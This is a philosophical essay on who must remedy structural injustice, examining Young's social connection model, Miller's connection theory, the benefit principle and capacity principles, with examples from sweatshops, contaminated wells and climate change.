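A large retailer has more power than anyone else in the supply chain, because it sets the specifications and the factories depend on its orders. It is also privileged, since big-name retailers usually make large profits. It could also act together with its competitors, so that none of them is undercut for paying more. It therefore has a lot of responsibility under Young's parameters. It should at least pay prices high enough for factories to pay the legal wage, and keep buying from factories that improve.

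But the retailer has an interest in cheap clothing. Young says that the most powerful agents often have the most to lose from change, and concludes that less powerful people have to put pressure on them. In the 1990s, activists handed out leaflets and demonstrated at branches of Gap, Disney, Nike and Victoria's Secret. According to Young, the companies at first denied any responsibility for factories they did not run, and later took some steps, which some observers have called cosmetic.

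A shopper has almost no power by herself, but she has some privilege. If wages are 6% of the retail price, a $20 shirt contains $1.20 in wages. Doubling the wages would add $1.20 to the price if the firms in between passed on only the extra cost. Most shoppers in rich countries could afford that, but they can't raise wages by paying more at the till, because the shop would keep the extra money. A shopper's responsibility is therefore mainly to join a campaign or support a law, and choosing the right shirt matters much less.

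A university that buys clothing for its sports teams and bookstore is a much larger customer and can write conditions into its contracts. Its students live close together and are easy to organise, so they have an unusual degree of collective ability. In 1999–2000, students on hundreds of American campuses held rallies, occupied administration buildings and went on hunger strike. Most of the student groups wanted their universities to join an independent, student-founded organisation that would monitor factories abroad. Many administrators replied that labour conditions in other countries were none of a university's business. Young thinks they were wrong, because a university that orders clothing takes part in the process that produces it. Some public buyers have accepted the point. Young notes that in April 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy city staff uniforms and other clothing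 only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

The garment worker has very little power and no privilege, but she has the strongest interest in change. She also knows things that nobody else in the chain knows, such as which exits the managers lock and when they falsify the hours records. Young cites research suggesting that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail, or even harm workers, when they exclude the workers. So the worker should help organise her colleagues and say publicly what is wrong. Where employers punish this, she can do it only with help from people further away, who can publicise her complaints, send money, and pressure whoever is blocking the union.

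These results are sensible, but Young gives the parameters no weights, so someone with much power and little privilege cannot compare her task with that of someone with little power and much privilege. The parameters also don't measure how much an agent adds to the harm, so a retailer that doubles its orders from sweatshops has a greater responsibility only if it also becomes more powerful or more privileged. Young can reply that liability deals with those who make things worse, but liability requires tracing causes, which she says is usually impossible in these cases.

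They also don't show which reform will work. Risse raises this problem about the book's first chapter, where Young criticises two American writers on welfare, Lawrence Mead and Charles Murray, for overstating personal responsibility. He agrees with her criticisms but thinks they settle little, since much of that debate was about why people stay poor and which programmes help. The same difficulty arises in the clothing trade, where economists argue that raising some workers' wages will put others out of work. Young answers that where normal wages are below subsistence, we should not accept normal market conditions. That is a good reason to want different conditions, but campaigners still need to know whether raising wages will close the factory.

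### Whether taking part is enough

On Gunnemyr's interpretation of the model, a person shares the duty to change an unjust structure if, and only if, she takes part in it. He rejects both halves of this claim. The "only if" would excuse a bystander who could easily help, an objection that belongs with the view that duties fall first on those able to help. The "if" makes taking part sufficient for sharing the duty, as Young explicitly holds in the book: "No one who participates in processes that produce structural injustice is exempt from responsibility".

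The philosopher Carol Gould objected in 2009 that Young's view comes close to blaming the victims. Seamstresses take part in the clothing trade, so they share the duty to change it. The problem is worse because Young counts a strong interest in change as a reason for greater responsibility, which implies that those who suffer most may have to do more than others.

The duty may also be too heavy for almost anyone. It seems harsh to expect a single parent with several badly paid jobs to campaign about garment factories as well. Better-off people have more time, but they also take part in the fishing industry and in processes that warm the climate or sustain inequality between the sexes and between races. McKeown, who accepts much of Young's view, has argued that our political responsibility in a global economy is "limitless" because everyone is connected to everyone else.

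Young answers both objections by saying that people have discretion over how they carry out their responsibility. Suppose someone takes part in thirty unjust structures and has four hours a week to spare. If she divided her time equally, each would get eight minutes a week, too little to achieve anything. She would do better to choose one or two. Gunnemyr adds that she can also choose when to act, for example by working on one cause in her twenties and another in retirement.

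Letting participants choose which injustices to work on answers the charge of overload reasonably well, but a well-publicised injustice may then attract thousands of helpers and an obscure one none, even though no participant has done anything wrong. The advice to go where one has most influence and to put the worst injustices first will only partly correct this, because people can't respond to injustices they haven't heard of.

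In reply to Gould's objection, Young adds that victims know the most about the harm they suffer. Outsiders who act without them may harm them in new ways or push for the wrong reforms. Gunnemyr supports her with the case of Cambodia, where a union campaign had recently improved garment workers' conditions, in his words, "from terrible to just really bad". Young's argument strongly supports giving workers a leading voice. It gives weaker support to the claim that they must speak up, since a person can have the best claim to lead a campaign without being obliged to risk her job for it.

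Some participants cannot act at all. McKeown describes teenage girls from Thailand, Laos, Burma and Cambodia whose parents sell them to Thai brothels. The girls sign contracts that bind them to work until the owner decides they have repaid their purchase price with interest. Some owners lock them in, and a girl who refuses to work may be badly hurt. Discretion over how to resist is of no use to someone in that position, and discretion over when to resist helps only if she gets the chance later. Some people will die before they do.

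Young's remaining defence is that her model blames nobody, and so cannot blame victims. Some philosophers doubt that she can keep blame out. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, thinks a person who puts off the duty for too long may deserve blame. Even if Young is right about blame, victims could still be criticized, because she says that people who do nothing "can and should be criticized". Gunnemyr suggests that she has in mind something like a teacher's comments on an essay, which can tell a student to read a certain work and rewrite a section without implying that the student is at fault. But Gunnemyr points out that these comments would still be inappropriate if the student could not get the work. In the same way, it is inappropriate to criticize a girl locked in a brothel for not challenging the system, however kindly the critic does it.

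Gunnemyr therefore amends the principle in two ways. First, he takes from McKeown the idea of an excuse, so that a participant has no duty while she has no reasonable opportunity to act. Second, he treats the duty as pro tanto, a weighty reason to act that stronger reasons can outweigh. Suppose a garment worker could join a union and still support herself, but would probably lose the wages that feed her family. In his view, she is able to act and so has a duty to join, but her duty to her family outweighs it. He also agrees with McKeown that young children and people with severe mental illness may be exempt, because they are not fully responsible agents.

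With these changes, taking part in an unjust structure gives a person a duty that circumstances can cancel or outweigh. This barely weakens Young's view in the cases she cares about most. A profitable retailer, an ordinary shopper and a university all have reasonable opportunities to act, and it is hard to see what stronger duty would stop them. The changes matter more for people in the middle of the supply chain. A subcontractor can now argue that his duty to keep his factory open, and his workers employed, outweighs his duty to raise their wages. He may be right, but somebody would have to examine his accounts to find out.

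Gunnemyr also doubts that people ultimately have the duty because they take part. Most participants help to cause the injustice, benefit from it, are morally responsible for it, can do something about it, or share some community with its victims. He thinks these ties explain why the anti-sweatshop movement's claims seem plausible, and that taking part is usually just a sign that one of them exists. His case is weakest on causation. If a purchase counts as a cause because it adds to a brand's revenue and so affects its next order, then nearly every participant is a cause, and his view of participants is close to Young's. But if only conspicuous or unusual acts count as causes, a single purchase does not, and the shopper's duty has to rest on something else, such as the money she saves because the seamstress earns so little.

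## Miller's view: several kinds of tie pick out who must remedy a harm

David Miller begins with the people who need help and asks who should give it, whereas Young begins with the people who take part in an unjust structure and asks what they must do about it. For Miller, then, taking part is only one possible reason for choosing someone to help. He gave an early version of this "connection theory" in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and developed it at length in his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007).

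### From an intolerable condition to a particular helper

Miller's premise is that some conditions are so bad that it is morally unacceptable to leave people in them when others could put them right. He concludes that we must make "some person or collective agent" answerable for ending such suffering (quoted in Brooks 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*). According to Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, Miller identifies these conditions by basic human rights, such as the rights to food, shelter, physical security, health care and education. A garment worker whose employer beats her or locks the fire exit is in such a condition, but the premise gives nobody a duty to help a shopkeeper who loses trade to a better shop.

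The helper has to be someone in particular. In his lecture on climate change, Miller says that if we claim only that human beings collectively must act, no person or group has a definite obligation, and everyone can pass the responsibility to somebody else. But the need for a particular helper doesn't show who it should be. One can agree that it would be terrible for nobody to rescue a hungry child and still ask, "Why me?" Miller answers that a person can have any of several ties to the child or to her condition, and that these ties give us reasons to choose him.

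Deciding who should remedy a harm is different from finding out who caused it. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, gives the example of three children whose parents go out to lunch. Joe, who is six, scatters his toys around the living room. The parents might tell Joe to tidy up because he made the mess, or his sister Joan because the children take turns and it is her day, or fifteen-year-old Jane because they left her in charge. Whether Joe made the mess is a matter of fact, but giving Jane the job is a decision that can be justified or unjustified. It would be unjustified if her parents did it out of spite.

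### The six ties

Suppose the only well in a village becomes undrinkable, and children will die within weeks unless somebody supplies clean water. We can vary how the water went bad and who is nearby to see how each tie on Miller's list helps determine who must supply clean water.

The weakest tie is causal responsibility, which means only being one of the causes of the harm. A lorry driver with no history of illness faints at the wheel, and his load of solvent runs into a village's well. He made no choice that led to the spill, let alone one that anybody could criticise. Still, if he comes round unhurt and nobody else has any connection with the village, most people would expect him, before a stranger, to raise the alarm and fetch water.

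Causation can't be the only ground for responsibility, because a well can also dry up in a drought that nobody caused. Page (2008) makes the same point about the climate in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*. If global warming turned out to be entirely natural, a rule that held only contributors responsible would require no one to help its victims, even if wealthy countries easily could. A harm can also have too many causes. The people who built a road beside the well are among the causes of the spill, and Dzah notes that it is often impossible to single out one condition as the cause.

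Moral responsibility is the most familiar tie. A factory manager who knowingly tips poisonous solvent into the well to save the disposal fee should pay for clean water. But he may be dead or penniless by the time anyone finds out, and Butt notes that other ties are especially useful in such cases. If only blameworthy people had to remedy harms, the villagers would also get no help after the lorry accident, since nobody was to blame for it.

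Outcome responsibility covers the results of people's choices, whether or not they deserve blame. Suppose a farmer uphill from the well carefully spreads an approved fertiliser, knowing that a little may seep into the ground, and it does. Like the lorry driver, she is a cause of the harm, but unlike him she chose an activity with a foreseeable side effect and kept the crop, so it seems fair that she should help before her neighbours do. Miller's test, which Dzah quotes, is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, regardless of what the person actually foresaw.

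Outcome responsibility alone, however, would require people to remedy far too many losses. In an example Dzah takes from Miller, a supplier loses his customers because another supplier sells better goods. The successful supplier could foresee the loss and is outcome responsible for it, but owes no compensation. Sometimes we hold people responsible for the gains and losses that result from their choices so that those gains and losses stay where they are.

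A firm in the next town sells bottled water, and its sales triple after the spill contaminates the well. The firm had nothing to do with the spill, but it would be shabby to keep the extra profit while families who cannot afford its bottles drink from the well. If either this firm or a furniture maker of the same size must help, the water firm seems the better choice because it is tied to the harm by benefit. If benefit were the only tie that counted, though, it would pick out nobody to remedy a disaster that enriched no one.

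The tie of community holds between people who share a family, a nation or some other group. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, explains it with Miller's example of a missing child. Anyone who can join the search has a reason to do so, but the child's parents have a further reason because she is theirs. Miller thinks that people also have extra reasons to help their compatriots, so the villagers' fellow citizens should send water before foreigners do. But he does not think that compatriots always take priority. It would be wrong to spend the afternoon socialising with a compatriot while a foreigner needed help that one could readily give. And a rule based on community alone would fail people in a country so poor that all their compatriots need help too.

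Finally, a foreign army unit is camped near the village with a machine for purifying water. The soldiers didn't damage the well, don't benefit from the damage and don't share the villagers' nationality. Their only tie to the villagers is their capacity to help, but that is enough to make them responsible for helping if nobody else can get there in time.

Capacity alone also ignores who caused the harm. Page imagines that a few countries caused climate change by ignoring cleaner ways of industrialising, while many others grew just as rich with low emissions. If only ability to pay mattered, the careless rich countries and the careful ones would owe the same. Miller allows that each of the six ties may be enough to give someone a duty, but he denies that any one always takes priority over the others.

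### Weighing the ties

To apply the theory, one finds everyone with a tie to the people in need, judges how strong each tie is in the circumstances, and gives the duty to whoever has the strongest. If several people's ties are about equally strong, they share the duty. Miller thinks "there is no algorithm" for settling disagreements about strength, and that we have to rely on our intuitions.

In the village, it is often easy to say who must remedy the harm. If the manager poisoned the well and has the money, he should pay for a new one, and the soldiers should supply water until it is ready. If he is bankrupt, the water firm and the villagers' compatriots might share the cost, but people will disagree about how much should come from the firm's extra profits and how much from taxes.

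We should weigh the ties rather than count them, because some of them nearly always occur together. On Miller's account, nobody is morally responsible for a result without also being outcome responsible for it, and whoever is outcome responsible has normally helped to cause it. The manager therefore has three ties through one act, while the soldiers have one. If we only counted ties, we would assign the remedy to a penniless wrongdoer before a rich bystander. Dzah and Brooks both think the theory needs a first stage that considers capacity, or something like it, before anyone weighs the other ties.

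Relying on intuition is riskier when the people consulted may have to pay. In the climate lecture, Miller observes that governments tend to choose whichever principles of justice suit their interests, since several are usually plausible. Similarly, a clothing brand will feel strongly that a government should protect its own citizens, while the government will feel just as strongly that the brand should give up some of its profits. Miller thinks that arguing from principle still does some good, because no country can present "everybody acts except us" as fair. This rules out the most selfish proposals, but it doesn't settle a dispute in which each party has a respectable argument that the other should pay.

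The ties also need adjustment when the harm is only a threat. Nobody is yet morally or outcome responsible for an AI catastrophe, though a developer may be responsible for raising the chance of one, and may already be profiting from the activity that raises it. Capacity needs no adjustment, since the ability to prevent something exists before it happens. Community hardly helps identify who must act, because the victims might come from every country, in which case everybody would have compatriots among them.

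### How this differs from Young's model

Iwaki distinguishes reparatory from remedial reasoning. Reparatory reasoning starts from who gained or contributed and who lost, and calls for a proportionate transfer from one to the other. Remedial reasoning starts from a problem that somebody must solve. Young and Miller both use remedial reasoning, and neither thinks that a duty to help implies guilt.

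Young and Miller disagree about who can have the duty. In Young's model, some social process must connect the parties. The soldiers beside the well would therefore not share the responsibility she describes if they had no dealings with the village, though they might still have a humanitarian reason to help. Miller includes them directly. This is a clear advantage when the participants in a harm are poor or have disappeared, because the duty can then fall on people who had no part in it.

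Past conduct also has a more definite place in Miller's theory than in Young's. Young leaves fault to the liability model and asks participants to look ahead, whereas Miller counts fault alongside capacity and benefit. He can therefore expect more from a brand that ordered from a factory it knew to be dangerous than from one that was deceived. He can also identify who should help a seamstress who lost the use of her hand in a fire last year, without having to show that helping her will change the clothing trade.

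But help for the seamstress may leave the trade exactly as it was. For Miller, the duty is to relieve a bad condition, and it ends when the person rises above the line. If the same orders and deadlines injure another worker next month, we must again pick out someone to help her. A defender of Miller can say that the bad condition is the danger to all the workers, not one woman's injury. The remedy is then a change in the trade, and a list of ties still helps to identify who should make it. That reading brings Miller closer to Young, and he would then need her advice about how people can act together.

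Miller is also reluctant to apply some of his own ties to global poverty. According to Iwaki, he bases rich countries' duties to the global poor on basic rights and on those countries' ability to help, rather than on their causal contribution and gains. Iwaki answers that affluent people have a more stringent responsibility because they contribute to the economic system that keeps others poor. He finds Miller's position hard to square with his earlier 1989 book, which describes capitalism within a single society as structurally exploitative. Iwaki prudently makes the economic claim conditional on the work of critics of global capitalism, since economists disagree about how far trade with rich countries causes or relieves poverty. Miller's theory can accommodate either answer to this factual question.

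### Owing something for an innocent gain

The benefit principle holds that a person can owe something merely because she gained. The argument for it is clearest when the gain comes from someone else's wrong.

Suppose an official with a grudge against Ana diverts her irrigation water to Ben's neighboring field without Ben's knowledge. Ana's failed crop costs her $5,000, while Ben earns $3,000 more than usual. The official then disappears. When Ben hears what happened, he agrees that the official wronged Ana. If he means it, he should want to undo the effects of the wrong where he can, and his extra $3,000 is one of them. He could give it up and be no worse off than if nobody had diverted the water, but Ana will be worse off unless somebody pays her.

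This reasoning also limits what Ben owes. Making him pay more than $3,000 would make him a victim of the official too. The remaining $2,000 of Ana's loss would have to come from someone with another kind of tie, such as the government that employed the official.

The wrong itself matters a good deal. Miller returns to his example of a picture that one man's grandfather stole from another man's grandfather, and supposes that the owner had refused to acknowledge a debt of about the same value. The argument for returning the picture then fails, although the family that has it benefits just as much.

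The benefit principle is attractive in the debate over climate costs because the people who emitted greenhouse gases in 1900 are dead, but people alive now still enjoy the wealth that came from burning coal. Iwaki quotes the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that responsibilities pass from one generation to the next along with the benefits of past environmental damage. Shue concludes that the developed nations should pay "at least to the extent of the unfair advantage previously taken". This is a reparatory version of the principle, in which a country owes at least as much as it gained.

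Miller has a version based on membership, which supports his view that nations inherit responsibility for past emissions. A person gains from her country's industrial past because she belongs to the nation, whereas Ben got his extra crop by chance.

Butt describes a broader version that assigns responsibility only by who has gained. These people are often, but not always, descendants of the emitters. A woman who moved to Germany last year benefits from its railways, though her grandparents may have been subsistence farmers in a country with hardly any emissions. A coal baron's great-grandson may have inherited nothing. The woman would have to pay under the "beneficiary pays" principle, while the great-grandson would have to pay under a "polluter pays" principle that follows family lines.

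Critics of both principles say that ignorance excused the early emitters, so their successors owe nothing. Butt reports the philosopher Rudolf Schüssler's complaint that making people pay anyway comes close to the old practice of punishing a whole clan. Others, such as Alexa Zellentin, reply that there were early signs that industry threatened the environment, and that someone who infringes another's rights can owe redress without being to blame.

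Butt offers a different reply. He accepts that the emitters were ignorant, but asks whether they would have acted differently had they known. If we are convinced that they would have carried on regardless, their ignorance made no practical difference, and he thinks it cannot cancel a duty that their successors would otherwise have. He suggests that we need not be certain of this, only convinced to something like the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

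The history since the mid-1980s gives Butt's claim some support, because emissions kept rising after governments knew about the danger. Basing a bill on what somebody would have done is still awkward, because a person who would have stolen something but never got the chance owes nothing for it. Butt can answer that the emitters did cause the damage, and that he uses the hypothetical question only to remove an excuse. He is also deciding who should pay, which is less serious than deciding whom to blame. His argument is strongest for governments and large companies, whose later behaviour we can observe, and weakest for the millions of people who were heating their homes.

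The benefit principle faces objections even when everybody agrees about the wrong. Ben never asked for the water, and people don't usually owe anything for benefits that others force on them, as when a neighbour paints her house and raises the value of the one next door. But the neighbour chose to pay for the painting, whereas Ben's gain was taken from Ana. The objection is stronger if Ben spent the money on his daughter's school fees before he heard about the canal. He no longer has the $3,000, and he might not have chosen that school on his usual income. It seems fair to ask him for less than $3,000, or to give him several years to pay.

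It is also hard to measure who gained, and how much. The $20 shirt has $1.20 of wages in it. If the legal wage would have been twice as much, the workers were underpaid by $1.20. The shopper gained that money if shops compete so fiercely that the saving lowers the price. Otherwise the retailer, the importer or the factory owner may have gained it, or a badly run factory may have wasted it. Economists would have to estimate how each firm's prices respond to its costs, but the firms in the supply chain keep their accounts private. Iwaki thinks it next to impossible to separate one agent's contribution or gain from the rest of the global economy, even when the agent is a company or a country.

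His solution is a global democratic forum in which the people concerned would discuss how to share the work. He hopes they would agree that the affluent have a stronger reason to act because they gain from the system, but that what each is able to do matters more in practice. This would largely remove the problem of measurement, but the benefit principle would then only be a reason for the affluent to contribute, not a way of calculating shares. No such forum exists yet.

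Another objection is that the principle treats very different people alike. Suppose the official had diverted the water for a bribe of $3,000. He and Ben would then have gained the same amount, and the benefit principle alone would require the same of both, though the official acted corruptly and Ben was asleep. Similarly, someone who spends years campaigning against sweatshops and someone who has never thought about them may save the same $1.20 on a shirt. Conversely, a firm that poisons a river and still loses money would owe nothing, because it has gained nothing. Miller can avoid these results because he also counts moral responsibility as a tie, and both the official and the firm have it. The results are a serious problem only for someone who relies on benefit alone.

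For the same reason, the principle deters some people but not others. A company that must hand over whatever it gains from a harmful practice has no financial reason to continue it. But charging Ben doesn't deter the official, and a charge limited to the gain doesn't stop people who cause harm out of spite or carelessness. Page concludes that any workable scheme for sharing climate costs should include at least the principles of benefit, contribution and ability to pay. That seems right, and it fits Miller's theory better than it fits the views of the principle's more ambitious defenders.

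### When those who caused the harm escape

A theory with several ties can also excuse the wrong people. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that on Miller's view a state may be causally and morally responsible for deprivation in another state and still have no duty to remedy it. Suppose one country's army destroys its neighbour's reservoirs, and a rich third country has close historical links with the victims and could rebuild them quickly and cheaply. If community and capacity together seem stronger than fault, the third country must do the rebuilding and the attacker pays nothing. That is unfair to the third country, and it teaches other governments that they can do damage without having to repair it.

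Miller can reply that relieving the victims and bearing the final cost are separate tasks. People without water can't wait for a tribunal, so the country that can rebuild soonest should start at once. It can then claim the cost from the attacker, which is still tied to the harm by moral responsibility. The attacker may also deserve punishment, which is a matter of backward-looking responsibility and doesn't depend on who did the rebuilding.

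The reply shows that people applying the theory can hold the attacker responsible, but not that they will. Because the theory has no algorithm for weighing the ties, someone could weigh them differently and let the attacker escape once the victims have water. An explicit rule that whoever relieves suffering on behalf of a wrongdoer acquires a claim against him would fix this. Miller could accept the rule without giving up anything important, since it settles who ultimately bears the burden and leaves the choice of first helper to intuition.

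Brooks also objects that no international mechanism ensures that the chosen states help, or that the guilty ones answer for what they did. He recommends an intermediate form of cosmopolitanism, the view that people have moral claims on one another as human beings, whatever country they belong to. Miller's climate lecture contains a partial answer to the objection about enforcement. He argues that a world government with coercive powers is unnecessary, and that nations would resist it if it existed. Instead, an international body could set targets, monitor countries and name those that default, and countries that comply could make trade agreements conditional on others' doing so too. He expects governments to keep to an agreement they think is fair, provided they believe the others are keeping to it.

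Much depends on that proviso. Miller notes that the United States had not ratified the Kyoto Protocol when he gave the lecture in 2008, more than ten years after governments negotiated it. But Brooks's complaint applies just as much to other ways of sharing duties, because neither the liability model nor Young's model includes a way to make an unwilling state do its share.

### Ties other than nationality

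In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks accepts much of Miller's theory but thinks it too narrow. He asks why nationality should be the only shared identity that counts. For Miller, a relationship can justify special duties only if it is valuable in itself, the duties are an integral part of it, and honouring them does not deprive outsiders of what they are due. The bond between members of a white supremacist organisation fails the first condition because it is too wrongful to be valuable in itself.

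Brooks argues that some religious bodies meet all three conditions. Roman Catholics share a public culture, value their membership and recognise duties to one another. Their Church runs schools and universities and sends missionaries across borders. Professions may qualify too. Academic philosophers referee one another's articles without pay and often identify more with the discipline than with their university. Brooks is less sure about companies. When Wael Ghonim, a marketing executive at Google, went missing in Egypt during the 2011 protests, his colleagues helped to secure his release. But it is unclear whether working for the same firm has the right sort of value, or whether such duties are integral to it.

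He thinks that nations should keep a certain priority, mainly because they can act more easily in global affairs. But that is a point about capacity, and it gives no reason to think that a compatriot's claim is stronger than a fellow believer's.

Miller's premise is also less restrictive than Brooks suggests. The premise is that we must hold "some person or collective agent" responsible, and a church or a company is a collective agent. Brooks is right that Miller writes mostly about nations and that a list of possible helpers should include everyone who can help, but Miller could add the missing helpers without changing the theory.

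Brooks conflates two things that a shared identity can do. It can connect helpers with victims, as when Catholics in Chicago send money to Catholics in Manila. It can also make a group of people able to act as an agent. A medical association can send doctors to an epidemic abroad because its members share a profession, but the patients do not share it. The association's tie to the patients is its capacity to treat them.

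## The view that duties fall first on those able to help

For Miller, the soldiers' ability to purify the villagers' water is one of six ties. Other philosophers give ability much more weight and defend versions of the capacity principle, the rule that duties fall on agents in proportion to their ability to act or pay.

### Rescue, vulnerability and the ability to pay

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for this view in a 1972 essay about famine relief. In his example, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He can wade in and save her, and would only muddy his clothes. Almost everyone thinks he must, even though he did not push her in, gains nothing from her accident, and does not know her. Singer concludes that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He denies that it matters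 how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

One can accept a duty to save the drowning child without going as far as Singer does. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, points out that if the person in the next seat suddenly fell seriously ill, it would be odd to refuse to help because we had not caused the illness. He also argues that if harm is wrong because it matters that people can pursue their interests, as he thinks it is, then we have reason to help people whose interests are in danger as well as reason not to endanger them. Someone who thinks harm is wrong only because it violates rights can reject this argument, but then needs another explanation of the duty to save the child.

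In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests depend on what we do, and that this responsibility is stronger the more we can affect those interests. He uses this to explain familiar duties, such as those of parents, whose children depend on them more than on anyone else. When people depend on what many others do together, he holds that the group must organise itself so that it can protect them. His account suits structural harm, in which hardly anyone can do much alone.

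Goodin also distrusts theories that begin by asking who caused the harm. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, quotes his view that naming someone as a cause is "the conclusion of a moral argument, not the premise of one". Jamieson thinks Goodin overstates the case, but gives an example that supports him. Campaigners against slavery in the 1790s spent much of their effort persuading British shoppers that they were helping to cause it. A 1791 pamphlet claimed that anyone who used a pound of West Indian sugar was in effect eating two ounces of human flesh. The shoppers already knew where sugar came from, and the argument was over whether buying it implicated them.

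The principle has had most influence in the debate about who should pay for climate change, where it is called "ability to pay". Caney combines it with the principle that polluters should pay for the harm they cause, provided this does not push them below a decent standard of living. That leaves some costs uncovered, because some climate change may have natural causes, some polluters are poor and others are dead. He calls these costs "the Remainder" and assigns them to the wealthy.

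The wealthy may protest that the Remainder isn't their fault. Caney replies that either the rich pay, the poor pay, or nobody does anything, and all three options burden people who did not create the problem. If nobody acts, the victims of climate change bear the whole burden. The protest therefore gives no reason to prefer one option over another. The rich have the least to complain about, because they can pay without giving up any reasonable interest.

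This answers the objection only once everyone who is at fault and has money has paid. If a polluter who can pay has not yet done so, the rich can point out a fourth option, which is to make that polluter pay.

### Being able to act and being able to pay

The agents able to act are often not the ones able to pay. The soldiers can run their machine but may have no money for spare parts, while a bank in the capital could buy a hundred machines but not operate them. A sensible plan can assign the task to one agent and the cost to another.

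Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, describes the philosopher Thomas Pogge's plan for an "Ecological Impact Fund". Governments would pay into the fund, which would reward companies according to how far they developed clean technologies and passed them on. The companies would do the work for the money, so the plan does not depend on their conscience, but it needs governments to contribute and somebody to measure each company's results.

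The two kinds of ability also call for different evidence. Caney compares paying for sea walls with preventing further warming. To charge the rich for the walls, we need to know what the walls will cost and who is rich, but not why the sea rose. To prevent further warming, we have to know which activities cause it and by how much, or we can't tell anyone what to do. We can therefore charge by wealth without tracing causes when the task is to repair or protect. When the task is to prevent a harm, applying the capacity principle requires the same science as applying its rivals, although we can still ignore who did what in the past.

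Ability to act is harder to compare than wealth because it takes many forms. Caney's examples include students, who can press their university to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, and lawyers, who can bring climate cases to court. A respected member of a community that dislikes climate policy can change minds there that an outsider could not. Some abilities are also temporary. A government has an unusual chance to act when an old power station is due for replacement, and loses it once the new one is built.

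Caney therefore starts with the tasks and works back to the people who can do each one. If the world needs clean energy, scientists have reason to work on it and funding bodies have reason to support them. Lawyers have reason to frame patent rules that reward inventors but let other countries share the inventions, and citizens have reason to campaign for research money. This is a good way to make sure every task has somebody to do it. It is less useful when a thousand people could do a task equally well, because the principle gives none of them more reason to do it than the others. One then has to choose on some other ground, such as who benefited from the harm or who was at fault, or draw lots.

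### Must one take part?

Because Young limits responsibility to participants, her model excuses outsiders who could easily help. Gunnemyr argues against this with a series of cases.

Gunnemyr returns to the girls whose parents sell them to Thai brothels. Suppose a group of people could, at little cost to themselves, reduce the demand for prostitution, change the social norms that support the trade and improve the incomes of the families who sell their daughters. Nobody in the group has bought sex from the girls, owned a brothel or encouraged the belief that children owe their parents a debt. He thinks they plainly have a responsibility to act, yet Young's model implies that they have none. Her defender can't say that their responsibility is of a different kind because it isn't shared, since they would have to cooperate with each other, and with people outside the group, to get anything done.

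The case also shows a problem with limiting responsibility to participants. The owners, pimps and customers profit from the trade or enjoy it, so they are the least likely to end it. If nobody else has a duty to act, the girls will probably stay where they are.

Gunnemyr's next example is people who campaign against the trade in rhino horn or against fur farming, most of whom have never bought either product. Young wanted to explain why the claims of the anti-sweatshop movement seem right to so many people, and her explanation works for campaigners who buy clothes. But it implies that the rhino horn campaigners are wrong to think they have a responsibility to protest. This example is weaker than the brothel example, since one could say that the campaigners are doing something admirable that nobody could demand of them. That is much harder to say about people who could cheaply free enslaved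 teenagers.

McKeown calls this the "falling-through-the-gaps" objection, and answers that there are no gaps in the modern world. One global economy connects everyone, so everyone already takes part in the larger process to which the Thai brothels belong. But in *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), she distinguishes three things Young might have meant by "connection" and finds a problem with each. If it means depending on the injustice, for example, it leaves out the victims, whom Young wants to include.

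Gunnemyr accepts that McKeown's answer deals with his first cases but thinks it weakens the appeal of Young's idea. Someone who buys a shirt plausibly acquires a responsibility towards the people who sewed it, but it is much less plausible that buying bread at the supermarket gives her one towards girls in a Thai brothel.

He then imagines a community of scientists who aren't connected to garment workers even through the global economy, because they have lived off the grid for many years and don't trade with the outside world. They have invented something that would greatly improve conditions in garment factories. The workers would welcome it, the factory owners and brands would not lose much, and the scientists would lose almost nothing by sharing it. It seems wrong for them to keep it to themselves, even though they have no part in the economy that produces the clothes.

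In a companion case, the victims are cut off instead. A research group learns by accident of an injustice on a remote island and could easily help to end it. Gunnemyr notes that about a hundred isolated societies still exist, so the case is less fanciful than it sounds. He also asks whether a group that could have obstructed the Khmer Rouge without great sacrifice would have had no responsibility to do so because the regime had sealed Cambodia off. His other real example, North Korea, is weaker, since the country trades with China.

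McKeown could accept all this because, as Gunnemyr says, she leaves open whether other kinds of connection may also create responsibility. His cases therefore refute an amended version of Young's view that McKeown does not quite hold. The larger difficulty with her reply is that if everyone takes part, taking part does not help us decide who should act on the brothels first. That would depend largely on who was able to act.

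Young's defenders have a better reply, which is to separate justice from humanitarian aid. The passer-by at the pond must save the child, but as a matter of aid rather than justice, because he has had no earlier dealings with her. The scientists may be in the same position, with a duty to help that is not the kind Young described. Gunnemyr's cases cannot rule this out, because helping takes little sacrifice in all of them, and an easy rescue is required whether the duty is strong or weak. To find out whether participants must do more than bystanders, we would need cases in which helping takes a large sacrifice, and there many people would expect more of the brothel's customers than of a stranger. So ability seems to be enough for some duty, while taking part may increase how much a person must give up to fulfil it.

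Gunnemyr has another argument that does not depend on the cases. He thinks all four of Young's parameters concern capacity. Power, privilege and the ability to organise clearly do, and interest does too if what the victims can contribute is their knowledge. Capacity therefore determines what a person must do, but on Young's view it has no bearing on whether she must do anything. Gunnemyr finds this odd and sees no satisfying explanation for it.

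Ability can determine what someone must do to help without determining whether he must help. If a man promises to help a friend move house, he has to turn up because he promised, and his strength decides whether he carries the sofa or the lamps. A stronger man across the street who has promised nothing is free to stay at home. Young could say that taking part in a structure creates a duty, as the promise does. But the friend can manage without the man across the street, while the child in the pond cannot manage without the passer-by. The argument therefore adds little support beyond the brothel case.

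### Intervention-responsibility

Jamieson defines a kind of responsibility based on ability, which he calls "intervention-responsibility". An agent has it for any undesirable state of affairs that the agent could significantly mitigate "without excessive cost". The agent need not have caused the state, gained from it or taken part in it. Jamieson regards his view as close in spirit to Young's, but it does not require participation, as hers does.

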